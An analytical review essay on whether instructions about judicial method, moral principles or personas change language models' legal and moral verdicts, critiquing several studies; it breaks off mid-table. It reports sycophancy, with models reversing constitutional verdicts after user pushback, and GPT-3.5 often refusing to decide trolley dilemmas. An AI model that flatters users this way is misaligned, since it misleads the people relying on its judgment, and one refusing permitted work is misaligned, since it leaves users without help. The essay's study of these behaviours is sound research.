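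In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a post summarizing the research, Posner and Saran (2025) describe GPT-4o's formalism as "deeply embedded in its architecture". Anthropic's Claude drafted the post, and they lightly edited it. A few prompts in one case show only that these particular instructions failed to produce the judges' pattern, which is not enough to establish the claim about architecture.

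### The legal scholar

One prompt did produce a sympathy effect, but the published article is inconsistent about what the effect was. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was "a legal scholar analyzing the case" and to say whether the trial court's ruling was correct, in order to get around its suspected bias towards affirming. It still agreed with the conviction at a high rate when the precedent was Šainović, but it disagreed much more often than before when the precedent was Vasiljević, so it followed precedent more closely as a scholar than it had as a judge.

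The article reports that GPT-4o, in the role of a scholar, agreed with the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often than with the unsympathetic defendant's, which is the opposite of what the judges did. Yet the article says that this result brought GPT-4o "closer to judges in a critical way". Gemini 2.5 Pro was also harsher on the sympathetic defendant in a later test, and a note in the article says that this contradicts the judges' behaviour. In its discussion of newer models, the article also says that prompting had never elicited a sympathy effect from GPT-4o.

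Earlier versions of the paper do not resolve the contradiction. In the abstract of the working paper dated 17 January 2025, Posner and Saran wrote that prompting had "little success" in making the model act more like human judges. On the paper's page at SSRN, a repository for working papers, they say "no success". Neither phrase shows which defendant the scholar prompt favoured.

The article either names the wrong defendant in that sentence or names the right one and draws the wrong conclusion. The other published figures suggest that it names the wrong one. As an invented example, suppose that GPT-4o, acting as a scholar, agreed with Horvat's conviction in 92 percent of runs with Šainović as the precedent and 52 percent with Vasiljević, and with Vuković's conviction in 100 and 84 percent. These rates would reproduce the reported 22-point average gap from the judges. They would also give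 a larger precedent effect than the original prompt did and a sympathy effect of about the reported statistical strength (p = 0.012). The model would then be more lenient to Horvat, as the judges were.

The direction printed in the article fits those figures less well. Assuming 25 runs per version, any results that were harsher on Horvat and had equally strong effects would give an average gap of about 24 points or more. The discrepancy is small and depends on that assumption, so only the individual results can settle the question.

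Posner and Saran's claim that this sympathy effect was slightly stronger than the judges' is wrong or unsupported in either case. They compared p-values, 0.012 for the model and 0.025 for the judges. But a p-value depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the effect, and they had far more model runs than judges. In the invented example above, the model's sympathy effect is 20 points and the judges' is 37.

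The effect could also be due to chance. The researchers tested for a sympathy effect under five prompts: three that mentioned sympathy or regret, the scholar prompt, and one that told GPT-4o to imagine it was a subject in a social science experiment. If none of these prompts had a real effect, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.012 or lower.

They suggest that GPT-4o can depart from formalism only when "we ask it not to act like a judge". But the experimental-subject prompt also removed the role of judge, and GPT-4o still followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect. The scholar prompt changed the role, but it also asked whether a ruling was correct instead of whether to affirm it, and it asked for the answer in different words. Any of these changes could have altered the verdicts.

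Posner and Saran also mention in a note that they asked GPT-4o to decide a case unethically. It first responded with a lecture, then wrote an opinion as an "unethical judge" but surrounded it with disclaimers. They do not report the verdict.

### GPT-5 and the car accident

The evidence on GPT-5 is less relevant to realism than it first appears. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran reran the car accident case to address a concern raised by the researchers Gui and Toubia that when an experimenter changes one detail in a prompt, a model may assume that other, unstated details have changed too. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model that it is in an experiment and what the experimenter is varying. Posner and Saran say they followed both recommendations, and give "instructing the LLM to directly consider sympathy" as an example of the second. GPT-5 again followed the expected law in every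 run.

But the system prompt printed in the article doesn't mention realism or instruct GPT-5 to weigh sympathy. It tells the model that the accident's location, the court and the parties' sympathetic characteristics "are deliberately specified and should be treated as given". This is an instruction to accept the facts of the case, not to award more to a likeable plaintiff.

The rerun therefore shows that GPT-5's verdicts stayed the same after a change to the prompt. If the rerun had 200 runs, like the original, the data would put the overall rate of departures from the expected law at no more than about 1.5 percent. The data would not show what GPT-5 does when told that justice should sometimes override the law.

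### Constitutional cases, where the method did matter

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) found that instructions about judicial method could reverse a model's verdict. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus two questions that the US Supreme Court had recently decided. One was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability, when a fetus could survive outside the womb, are unconstitutional. The other was whether the Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions. The models had to answer under the law as of 1 June 2022, shortly before the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

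Each prompt began "You are a Supreme Court Justice" and asked for a three-page opinion that opened with a clear yes or no. One prompt specified no method. Another asked for a liberal, living-constitutionalist approach, which treats the Constitution's meaning as developing over time. It named Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall as examples. Two others described the justice as an originalist, who reads the text as the public would have understood it when it was adopted.

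The short originalist prompt said nothing more about the method. The long one added that the original meaning is often unclear. It told the model to treat that meaning as settled only if at least 75 percent of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise the justice could consider precedent, the competence of courts and moral reasoning, among other things. The two models gave the same answers to every prompt:

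| Instruction | Are all pre-viability bans unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Yes | No |
| Living constitutionalist | Yes | No |
| Originalist, short | No | Yes |
| Originalist, long | Yes | Reported inconsistently |

The short originalist prompt reversed the default verdict on both questions in both models. The long prompt restored the default answer on abortion. On admissions, Coan and Surden report a yes in their results table but write in the text that the models adhered to precedent. Whichever is right, the two originalist prompts led to opposite answers on abortion, so the verdict depended on what else the prompt said about originalism, not on the label alone.

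Coan and Surden describe a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a constitutional case still requires value judgments when a model decides it. Some of those judgments move to whoever writes the prompt, who has to choose a method and how to describe it. If that person specifies no method, the model's training in effect supplies one. When Coan and Surden asked whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes, would stop Colorado's governor from moving into someone's house, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached opposite conclusions, with one applying the word "soldier" literally and the other not.

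The evidence is thin, as Coan and Surden acknowledge. They call their work a simple simulation and say a more robust one would have included the parties' briefs and run hundreds or thousands of queries. They appear to report only one answer per prompt from each model, so their results don't show how often an originalist prompt would lead to the other verdict. Pure chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because the two models agreed on all eight prompts, which would happen about once in 256 attempts if every verdict were a coin flip.

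It is less clear that the models were applying originalism. Coan and Surden note that most scholars think the Fourteenth Amendment, as originally understood, permits affirmative action, yet both models rejected it when told to be originalists. They suggest that the models may have learned to associate originalism with political conservatism. The models may also have associated it with the real Court's conservative majority, which had decided both cases the same way before the simulation. If so, the prompt worked more like an instruction to be a conservative justice than an instruction to investigate what the text meant in 1868.

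The verdicts were also easy to reverse. When Coan and Surden followed up each answer with standard arguments for the other side, both models reversed their verdicts in all eight cases. For example, after the living-constitutionalist prompt had produced an opinion in favour of abortion rights, they told ChatGPT to consider that the Constitution never mentions abortion and that most states had banned it when the Fourteenth Amendment was adopted. ChatGPT changed its answer, even though living constitutionalism has familiar replies to both points.

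Coan and Surden attribute the reversals to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The wording of their messages to the models makes this plausible. The message about abortion asserted that it was "not a right deeply rooted in American history and traditions", and then told the model to "rewrite your decision". A user who asks for a rewrite probably wants a different result. But the arguments themselves might also have changed the models' decisions, and the simulation cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would ask for a rewrite without any arguments in some runs, and present arguments from both sides together in others.

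### Does open-textured law explain the contrast?

Lawyers call a rule open-textured when its words leave real doubt about how it applies. The Constitution's guarantees of liberty and equal protection are open-textured, so a judge's philosophy can affect the outcome much more than it could under a ninety-day filing deadline. This may explain why the instructions worked for Coan and Surden, whose questions were open-textured, but failed for Posner and Saran, whose question was not.

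Horvat's appeal does not fit that explanation well, because the law on aiding and abetting was also unsettled enough for a realist or natural-law judge to reverse.

A better explanation may be that originalists have well-known positions on abortion and affirmative action, the issues in Coan and Surden's two cases, while realists have none on whether help must be specifically directed at a crime. To an American lawyer, "originalist" strongly suggests a verdict in both of those cases. GPT-4o had to infer what realism implied about military aid, and it could reasonably have decided to affirm.

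The amount of other material probably mattered too. GPT-4o received a few lines about judicial philosophy along with a long case file. Coan and Surden supplied none of the parties' briefs, so the description of the method made up a large part of the models' input. They also used different models, and on Horvat's appeal, models from the same company had differed a lot even without any instruction about philosophy.

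Research on other kinds of rules also suggests that an instruction has more effect when it indicates which way to lean. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged scenarios under written rules, with instructions to read the rule broadly, to read it narrowly, or with no instruction about interpretation. Without such an instruction, most leaned towards broad readings, but they disagreed with one another about many of the 56 rules.

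Guidance on interpretation reduced that disagreement. The researchers measured it by entropy, which is zero when all the models agree and highest when they are evenly split. With two possible answers, a three-to-two split among five models has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a four-to-one split has 0.72. Lower entropy implies that the guidance changed some judgments, but it does not show that they moved in the intended direction, since the models can also agree on the wrong reading.

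Giving a model a detailed profile of a judge is another way to make a philosophy more specific. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) does this with real Supreme Court justices. Its profile of Chief Justice Roberts, for instance, describes his deference to other branches of government, and a separate tool supplies each justice's voting history. But the project simulates the justices' questions at oral argument, not their votes, so it does not show whether such a profile would change a verdict.

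The car accident case could test the open-texture explanation directly, because the parties, the injuries and the damages cap can stay the same while the law changes from Wyoming's firm rule to South Dakota's open-textured standard. If open texture is what lets an instruction change a verdict, telling GPT-5 to be a realist should make it avoid the cap more often under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule. If GPT-5 applied the cap equally often under both, even when the prompt plainly said that injured people deserve full compensation, that would be much stronger evidence of fixed formalism than GPT-4o's verdicts in Horvat's case.

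## Do models follow an instruction to apply a moral principle?

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences, which here means saving as many lives as possible. Deontology judges an act by duties and rights, and a strict deontologist refuses to sacrifice one person to save others, however many there are. Each principle implies a verdict in most such dilemmas, so it is easier to tell whether a model followed one of them than whether it followed "realism" in Horvat's appeal.

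Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini on 41 dilemmas. The last is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering. They told each model to choose between intervening and doing nothing, and collected 65,575 responses under four prompts. They ran o3-mini 25 times with each prompt on each dilemma, and generally ran the older models more often, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3.

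The researchers chose trolley problems because the principles plainly conflict and because others had already recorded how people answer them. They do not expect any legal system to let software decide who lives.

### The four prompts

One prompt gave the dilemma with no principle. The deontological prompt made human dignity the guiding factor. Under it, reducing a person to an object or a mere means always compromises dignity, which is absolute and allows no weighing or counting. The model was to disregard good intentions and the chance to save far more lives. This approximates German constitutional law, under which the Constitutional Court struck down a statute that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to protect people in a building.

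The utilitarian prompt was much shorter. It made utility the guiding factor and defined maximising utility as saving as many lives as possible.

The balancing prompt reused most of the deontological text but made dignity a "flexible boundary" instead of a rigid one. Under it, treating someone as a means compromised dignity only sometimes, and the intention and the number of lives saved were both relevant. The prompt still opened by naming dignity as the guiding factor, so it was not a request to weigh two principles equally.

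None of these instructions used the words "deontology" or "utilitarianism". This strengthens the design, because a label may trigger an association instead of moral reasoning. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that simply matches "utilitarian" with "maximize welfare".

### What the three models did

The table shows how often each model intervened across all 41 dilemmas. Engel and colleagues report most of these rates directly, but the GPT-3.5 rates are derived from their counts and pooled averages.

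| Prompt | GPT-3.5 intervened | GPT-3.5 refused to decide | GPT-4 intervened | o3-mini intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principle | 54% | 24% | 79% | 76% |
| Deontological | 14% | 69% | 70% | 13% |
| Balancing | 11% | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| Utilitarian | 82% | 5% | 87% | 82% |

The deontological prompt, five paragraphs about the absolute value of dignity, lowered GPT-4's intervention rate by only nine points but o3-mini's by 62. The balancing prompt raised GPT-4's rate by ten points and lowered o3-mini's by only three, which could be chance.

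Engel and colleagues predicted that models would intervene least under the deontological prompt, more under the balancing prompt and most under the utilitarian one. The pooled rates followed this order, at 29, 49 and 84 percent, but of the three models only o3-mini did. GPT-4 intervened slightly more often when told to balance than when told to save the most lives, and GPT-3.5 intervened slightly less often when told to balance than when told that dignity is absolute. The pooled balancing rate is also well below the 64 percent rate with no principle, almost entirely because GPT-3.5, which supplied half of the balancing responses, usually refused to decide.

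The researchers counted refusals as decisions not to intervene, which overstates how closely GPT-3.5 followed the deontological prompt. When it made a decision under that prompt, it intervened about 44 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when it had no principle to follow. The instruction may have changed some of its decisions, but it mainly caused GPT-3.5 to refuse to decide. Many of the refusals were brief apologies, and others were statements that a language model should not decide a moral dilemma.

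*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found that this kind of scoring can produce a false result. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to the trolley problem. Himmelreich traced this to safety refusals, which the question "Should I...?" tended to trigger. When asked instead whether the act is morally permissible, GPT-4o and the three other OpenAI models in the study all gave mostly utilitarian answers.

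A refusal can still be useful to a judge who wants advice, because it signals that the case is hard. Engel and colleagues compare GPT-3.5's refusals to the "passive virtues", the legal scholar Alexander Bickel's term for the ways courts avoid ruling on controversial questions. But other models may not refuse in hard cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that models allocating kidneys rarely expressed indecision, unlike people.

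### One instruction in three dilemmas

The averages don't show the large differences between dilemmas. In the footbridge problem, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people who would pull the lever would not push the man. A common justification is the doctrine of double effect. The person who pulls the lever foresees a death but does not need it to save the five, whereas the person on the bridge uses the man's body to stop the trolley.

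| Prompt | GPT-4, bystander | GPT-4, footbridge | o3-mini, bystander | o3-mini, footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principle | 100% | 44% | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Deontological | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Balancing | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Utilitarian | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Some of these figures also come from the pooled averages. The article's text says that GPT-4, when given no principle in the footbridge case, did nothing in 44 percent of runs, but that figure fits the pooled average only if it is the share of runs in which the model pushed the man.

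GPT-4 followed the deontological instruction perfectly in the footbridge dilemma but did not follow it in the lever dilemma. GPT-3.5 was similarly inconsistent with the utilitarian instruction, pulling the lever in 99.5 percent of runs but never pushing the man off the footbridge. Testing either model on only one of these dilemmas would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether it follows such instructions.

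Engel and colleagues treat GPT-4's behaviour at the lever as a failure to follow the instruction, but it can also be read as following it. The deontological prompt defines a violation of dignity as treating someone as an object or a mere means. The man on the footbridge is a means of stopping the trolley, but the person on the side track is not, since the plan would work just as well if the track were empty. Many deontologists accept diverting the trolley for this reason. The prompt also contains no rule that distinguishes killing from letting die.

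This reading might explain much of GPT-4's overall result. Besides the transplant case discussed below, only four of the 41 dilemmas, including the footbridge, clearly use a person's body as the tool. If GPT-4 had usually intervened in those four and the prompt had stopped it from doing so, its overall rate would have fallen by almost ten points, which is about how much it fell. But the prompt's ban on counting lives also removes the usual reason for pulling the lever, and o3-mini applied the ban that way. A German constitutional lawyer would probably agree with o3-mini. A legislature that wants that result should write the prohibition into the prompt instead of relying on the word "dignity".

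The third case is about a transplant surgeon who can save five patients by killing a healthy one for her organs. Engel and colleagues report that GPT-4 intervened almost every time under every prompt. o3-mini declined to intervene in 72 percent of runs with no principle, 76 percent with the balancing prompt, and all runs with the deontological prompt. With the utilitarian prompt, it always intervened.

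However, the transplant dilemma printed in their appendix ends with "If you pull the lever, Bob will do nothing." Bob is the surgeon, so pulling the lever would spare the healthy patient. If the models received this text, GPT-4's constant intervention may mean that it always chose to spare her. Under the deontological prompt, that choice would fit its refusal to push the man better than a choice to remove her organs would. o3-mini's responses make sense only if it took "intervene" to mean removing the organs. The two models may therefore have answered opposite questions, so their transplant results can't safely be used to compare them.

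### What the intervention rate measures

The same problem affects the whole set in a milder form. Engel and colleagues count every intervention as a utilitarian choice that sacrifices a smaller number of people for a larger one. But in ten of the 41 dilemmas, pulling the lever kills no human. In one of these, it saves five people but destroys the Mona Lisa. In four other dilemmas, pulling the lever costs more lives than it saves, such as when it saves a best friend but kills five strangers.

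In seven dilemmas, pulling the lever saves at least one person and kills nobody, so even someone who treats dignity as absolute should pull it. A perfect deontologist would pull it only in those seven, a rate of 17 percent. The rate for o3-mini was close to that, at 13 percent, which suggests that it may have distinguished to some degree between dilemmas when applying the principle, and not just refused to pull the lever.

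Someone who only counted lives would intervene in at most about 90 percent of the dilemmas, because in four of them intervening loses more lives than it saves. GPT-4 was already at 79 percent with no principle, so the utilitarian prompt had little room to raise the rate. Its 70 percent under the deontological prompt is still much too high for a strict ban on trading lives, so the finding that GPT-4 did not apply such a ban holds despite these problems.

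### Applying one principle and balancing two

Applying a single principle is a simpler task than balancing two, because balancing requires a rate of exchange. Let *B* be the number of lives an act saves minus the number it costs, and let *c* be how many lives the wrong of killing someone counts for. A decider who balances the two considerations intervenes when

*B* > *c*

For a utilitarian, *c* is zero, and for someone who thinks dignity is absolute, it is infinite. Anyone who balances has a value in between, which the prompt does not specify. In the footbridge case, *B* is four, because pushing the man saves five people and kills one. If two models both balance, one with *c* = 3 will push him and one with *c* = 10 will not.

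For this reason, o3-mini's 96 percent intervention rate on the footbridge does not prove that it ignored the instruction to balance. The small change in its overall rate does not prove this either, because it may have been balancing even without the instruction. With no principle, it usually pushed the man but usually declined the transplant, though both acts save five people by killing one. Engel and colleagues did not predict whether the balancing prompt should raise or lower the rate compared with no instruction. Their conclusion that o3-mini is "unwilling to balance" is therefore stronger than their evidence supports.

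The practical complaint is more convincing. A legislature that called dignity "the guiding factor" would presumably expect the instruction to make some difference. It made no clear difference to o3-mini's verdicts, and GPT-4 became more willing to sacrifice people.

A better test would vary the number of people on the track. A model that pushes one man to save two people gives dignity almost no weight. If another model refuses to push him to save five but pushes him to save fifty, its threshold lies between those numbers, and an experimenter could check whether the threshold rises when the prompt gives dignity more weight.

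When asked, models can at least state how much weight each morally relevant feature of a case should get. In *Discerning What Matters*, six models divided 100 points among such features. Human raters preferred three models' weightings to those of ordinary people, and the other three models did not do significantly worse than ordinary people. This does not show that the weights determined the models' verdicts.

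One prompt in *Where Paths Split* (2026) gives deontology a percentage weight and tells the model to decide close cases in favour of the framework with more weight. This is more definite than "flexible boundary", but a weight of 70 percent still does not establish how many lives would justify pushing the man. The rule for close cases also treats weights of 51 percent and 90 percent alike.

### Whose principle should the model apply?

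The rule of law requires judges to apply the values that the legislature or earlier courts have chosen, whatever their own preferences. Engel and colleagues argue that a model with its own moral leanings threatens the rule of law if instructions cannot override them, because a judge who relies on its advice may apply values that the model acquired in training and that no voter or legislator approved. A court could not have learned from OpenAI's public documentation that GPT-3.5 would refuse hard cases or that GPT-4 would resist the deontological prompt. Engel and colleagues conclude that legislators should not allow models to influence morally difficult cases until tests show that the decisions fit the law's values, and that every new version needs testing again.

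Much of the article compares the models' choices with the public's, but this argument does not depend on whether they agree. When given no principle, the models intervened in 64 percent of responses, compared with an average of 52 percent for people. In dilemmas where the human rate was ten percentage points higher, the models' rate was only about three points higher.

But average human judgments don't set legal rules. In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court refused to let people justify killing one person to save others, and it did not base that ruling on a survey of public opinion. The human figures are also weak, because many come from a trolley game on the website neal.fun, and the footbridge figure of zero percent comes from two people. In disputed cases, an average may not describe a view that people share. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on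 1,618 real-life dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgments only where people largely agreed.

Engel and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate how people would decide. They conclude that the models overestimate how utilitarian people are, but most of this error came from GPT-3.5. On a scale from zero ("almost none" would intervene) to six ("almost all"), GPT-4's average estimate was 3.24 and the human average was 3.27. So a wrong overall impression of what people would do does not explain why GPT-4 intervened more often than they did.

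One objection to the rule-of-law argument is that newer models follow instructions better. Engel and colleagues partly agree, writing that o3-mini's response to the deontological prompt suggests that the concern is considerably smaller for reasoning models. But they think o3-mini still falls short because it did not balance. They also acknowledge that they did not give the models worked examples, ask them to reason step by step or train them further, any of which might have helped.

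Reasoning may not explain the difference. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), researchers set up two versions of GPT-4o, one as a deontologist and one as a utilitarian. Each reliably gave responses that fitted its principle, although GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. GPT-4's resistance to deontology therefore looks more like a feature of one old model than a limit on what instructions can do.

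Whether current models still fail to balance moral principles is an open question. Research on steering models towards a moral view is fairly rare. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that only 13 tested steerability, while 37 relied on artificial dilemmas. Newer experiments also tend to assign one framework at a time, which doesn't test whether a model can combine two sensibly. For example, *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gives models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 trolley-type dilemmas under ten framings, including egoism, altruism and a default with no framework.

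Training can have the same limitation. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, to make one version of a model more utilitarian and another more deontological. Both then favoured the intended framework even when the prompt did not mention it. Training for virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, worked less well. The prompts in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) list the competing values in a dilemma but instruct the model to resolve it "strictly through" a single framework. This teaches a model to apply the framework it is given. That is useful to a court applying an absolute rule, but less useful to one whose law requires proportionality.

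### Facts can move a verdict without an instruction

The way a case is described can also change a model's verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this on 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

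They then rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways. A consequentialist version stated the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing innocent deaths and further crimes. An emotional version described suffering, such as the hostages' terrified screams. A relational version replaced strangers with people close to the decider, so that the hostages became "your family". They did not tell the models which principle to apply.

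Each model answered every version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the two actions. Averaging over these reduces the chance that an accident of wording explains the result. Sauter and Schirmer measured the shift as

shift = P(break the rule, with added context) − P(break the rule, original)

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. Nearly all became more willing to break it when the context changed, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept the rule more often at the start did not shift any less. GPT-5.1 shifted by about 5 points for consequences, 4 for emotion and 5 for relationships, and letting it reason before answering changed each of these shifts by less than two points.

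Many of these shifts are as large as the nine points by which the deontological prompt moved GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the models and dilemmas differ, but it means that a lawyer's description of the facts could move a verdict as far as a court's careful instruction about principle.

Whether such a shift is a fault depends on which fact caused it. Preventing "further crimes" is an extra benefit, so a utilitarian should give it weight. Hearing the hostages scream adds little that a reader could not have guessed. Family ties matter in many moral theories but should not matter to a judge. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas and found that such facts also made them more willing to break the rules. Relationships had the largest effect on people, at 12 points, and consequences the smallest, at 8, whereas consequences had the largest effect on most models. Sauter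 and Schirmer told participants to follow their first intuition, which may have favoured family loyalty over calculation.

The experiment did not test irrelevant additions, so part of the consequentialist and emotional effects could come from adding any sentence. This is less likely for relationships, where the rewriting barely changed the length. All three changes also favoured breaking the rule, so models may respond to relationships themselves or just follow whatever the new text supports. Making the gang leader a member of the decider's family would show which.

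Added context had much less effect on models when the dilemma contained an order. In one case, a soldier has orders to stand down while civilians are in danger. Extra details shifted people's answers substantially but hardly changed the models'. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training to follow instructions makes models treat the order in the story as binding on them. If that is right, a model judging a real case might defer too much to a command that appears in the evidence. Their explanation is a hypothesis based on a close reading of a few dilemmas, and it still needs testing.

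### Instructions compared with activation steering

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control these shifts in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, first with system prompts. To weaken the effect of family ties, they told the model to give everyone equal standing, and to strengthen it, they told the model that people owe more to those close to them.

Their other method, activation steering, changes the model's internal calculations directly. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. For each dilemma, the researchers subtracted the activations for the original version from those for the version with added context. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the context had made the model more willing to break the rule. They then added multiples of this average, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model answered.

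At the strongest setting, steering increased rule-breaking more than the prompts did for all three kinds of context. The prompt reduced rule-breaking more than steering did only for consequences. Steering lowered the model's accuracy on general tests by one to three points. However, users can adjust the strength of steering by degrees, whereas with a prompt they have to guess how strongly a phrase like "significant weight" will affect the model.

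However, the vectors probably don't control sensitivity to context. Each step in the consequentialist vector's strength raised rule-breaking by about 2.5 points on the original dilemmas, which did not spell out the benefits, and by 2.2 points on the rewritten ones, which did. The other two vectors followed the same pattern. The vectors therefore seem to make the model more or less willing to break rules in general. Sauter and Schirmer's measure does not reveal this because it compares steered answers to the rewritten dilemmas with unsteered answers to the originals. A court that used such a vector to reduce rule-breaking would have to apply it to every case. Rule-breaking would then fall for strangers and family members alike, and the gap between them would remain.

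*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) raises a similar doubt about steering towards a principle. The paper builds separate vectors for Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism in three small models and scores whether the model applies the framework, with no credit for only naming it or reaching its usual verdict. It reports that the two vectors are interchangeable. If so, adding one labelled "deontology" does not ensure that a model will reason like a deontologist.

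## Does giving the model an identity or profession change its judgments?

A persona prompt such as "you are a conservative person" leaves the model to work out what such a person would decide. The model may ignore the persona, or it may change its answers by more than real conservatives differ from everyone else. Anyone who uses a persona to stand in for a group therefore needs fidelity, meaning that the model's answers resemble the real group's. A large change in verdicts does not establish fidelity, because the model can change many verdicts by following a stereotype.

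### Political personas in self-driving-car dilemmas

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Many also gave their age, gender, politics and other details, so researchers can compare different groups' choices. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave 10,000 such dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model answered with no persona and then with each of 14 personas in seven opposing pairs, such as older and younger or conservative and progressive. The prompt named the persona and told the model to mirror its "knowledge and abilities".

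The researchers summarised each set of answers as nine numbers, one for each feature of the dilemmas. The number for social status, for example, is the probability of sparing higher-status characters minus the probability of sparing lower-status ones. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no preference. They then measured how far apart two personas were:

distance = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₉²)

Each *d* is the difference between the two personas on one feature. A distance of 0.48 could come from a gap of 0.48 on one feature and none on the others, or from a gap of 0.16 on each of the nine.

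GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, and its other pairs of personas were much closer. Among real people, age and gender made the most difference, and conservatives and progressives differed only a little. Much of the gap between GPT-4o's two political personas concerned social status. The conservative persona favoured high-status characters and the progressive persona favoured low-status ones. But real progressives, like every other group in the human data, leaned on average towards sparing the higher-status characters, though some groups leaned only slightly and others strongly.

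Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between each persona and the matching group of people. GPT-4o was 1.16 from real progressives with the progressive persona, and 0.85 from people in general with no persona. Since real progressives differ little from people in general, the persona almost certainly made GPT-4o less like real progressives. The conservative persona, at 0.90 from real conservatives, did not clearly help either.

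GPT-3.5 looks better on this test, because 13 of its 14 personas were closer to the matching group than the model without a persona was to people in general. But the real groups hardly differ, so the personas may simply have moved GPT-3.5 towards ordinary human answers. A stricter test would check whether the "older" persona is closer to older people than to younger ones. Llama 2 had the largest average distances between opposing personas, but it gave a clear answer to only 7 percent of dilemmas as a conservative, compared with 93 percent without a persona. The gap between its political personas is therefore based on the few dilemmas it answered clearly.

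### Personas compared with repetition and rewording

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measured persona effects and run-to-run variation in the same experiment. The researchers gave 15 models a standard 30-question moral psychology questionnaire. Respondents rate, from 0 to 5, how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong or how much they agree with a moral statement. Each model answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas, at a temperature of 0.1.

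Moral susceptibility here means the standard deviation of a model's average answers across personas, which ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 points. When a model answered the same question repeatedly as the same persona, the standard deviation was much smaller, at about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for the least stable models, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3. Even in those models, changing the persona moved answers at least twice as much as repeating the question. Higher temperatures would narrow this margin, because run-to-run variation rises quickly with temperature and susceptibility changes less.

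Costa and colleagues use "robust" to describe a model that answers consistently each time it plays a given persona, not one that resists the persona. The Claude models were by far the most robust, but they weren't unusually hard to influence. Across the 15 models, robustness was unrelated to susceptibility, meaning how easily a persona influences a model. The researchers suggest that later training determines robustness and that initial training on large amounts of text determines susceptibility. This is a guess based on differences between companies' models, since the researchers did not vary the training themselves. The experiment also doesn't test fidelity, because no real people matching the personas took the questionnaire.

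Rewording alone doesn't seem to explain persona effects either. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in seven models. The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases in every model and on all five sets of questions. The comparison somewhat favours personas, because the paraphrases also differ less in wording than the personas do.

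### Simulated members of the public

Courts often have to decide what a reasonable person would think or do. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes asking language models to play ordinary people and using their answers to check a judge's intuitions. One persona, for example, is Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leans Democrat, has a high-school education and an IQ of 102, and is "warm, compassionate, and responsible".

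In one test, a business tells a consumer there is no fee, but the fine print allows a $2.99 charge for each payment. Eight models used seven-point scales to rate how far the consumer had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Arbel compared their ratings with the answers lay people and legally trained people had given to the same questions.

The personas brought the average model about 0.3 points closer to lay people. Six of the eight models moved in that direction, which would happen by chance about 14 percent of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts just reaches conventional significance (p = 0.049). Arbel writes that the six models also moved away from the lawyers, but the average distance to the lawyers did not change significantly (p = 0.50). It is unclear who the lawyers were, because the text describes people from Harvard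 and Yale law schools and a footnote describes clerks in California courts.

In another test, a persona improved one judgment and worsened another. People and models read about accidents and rated the defendant's negligence on a 21-point scale. In some versions, 90 percent of people took the precaution the defendant skipped, and in others 10 percent did. The precaution was also either cheap or costly. The table shows how many points each change added to the rating.

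| Change in the story | People | Models without personas | Models with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precaution is common, not rare | 5.0 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
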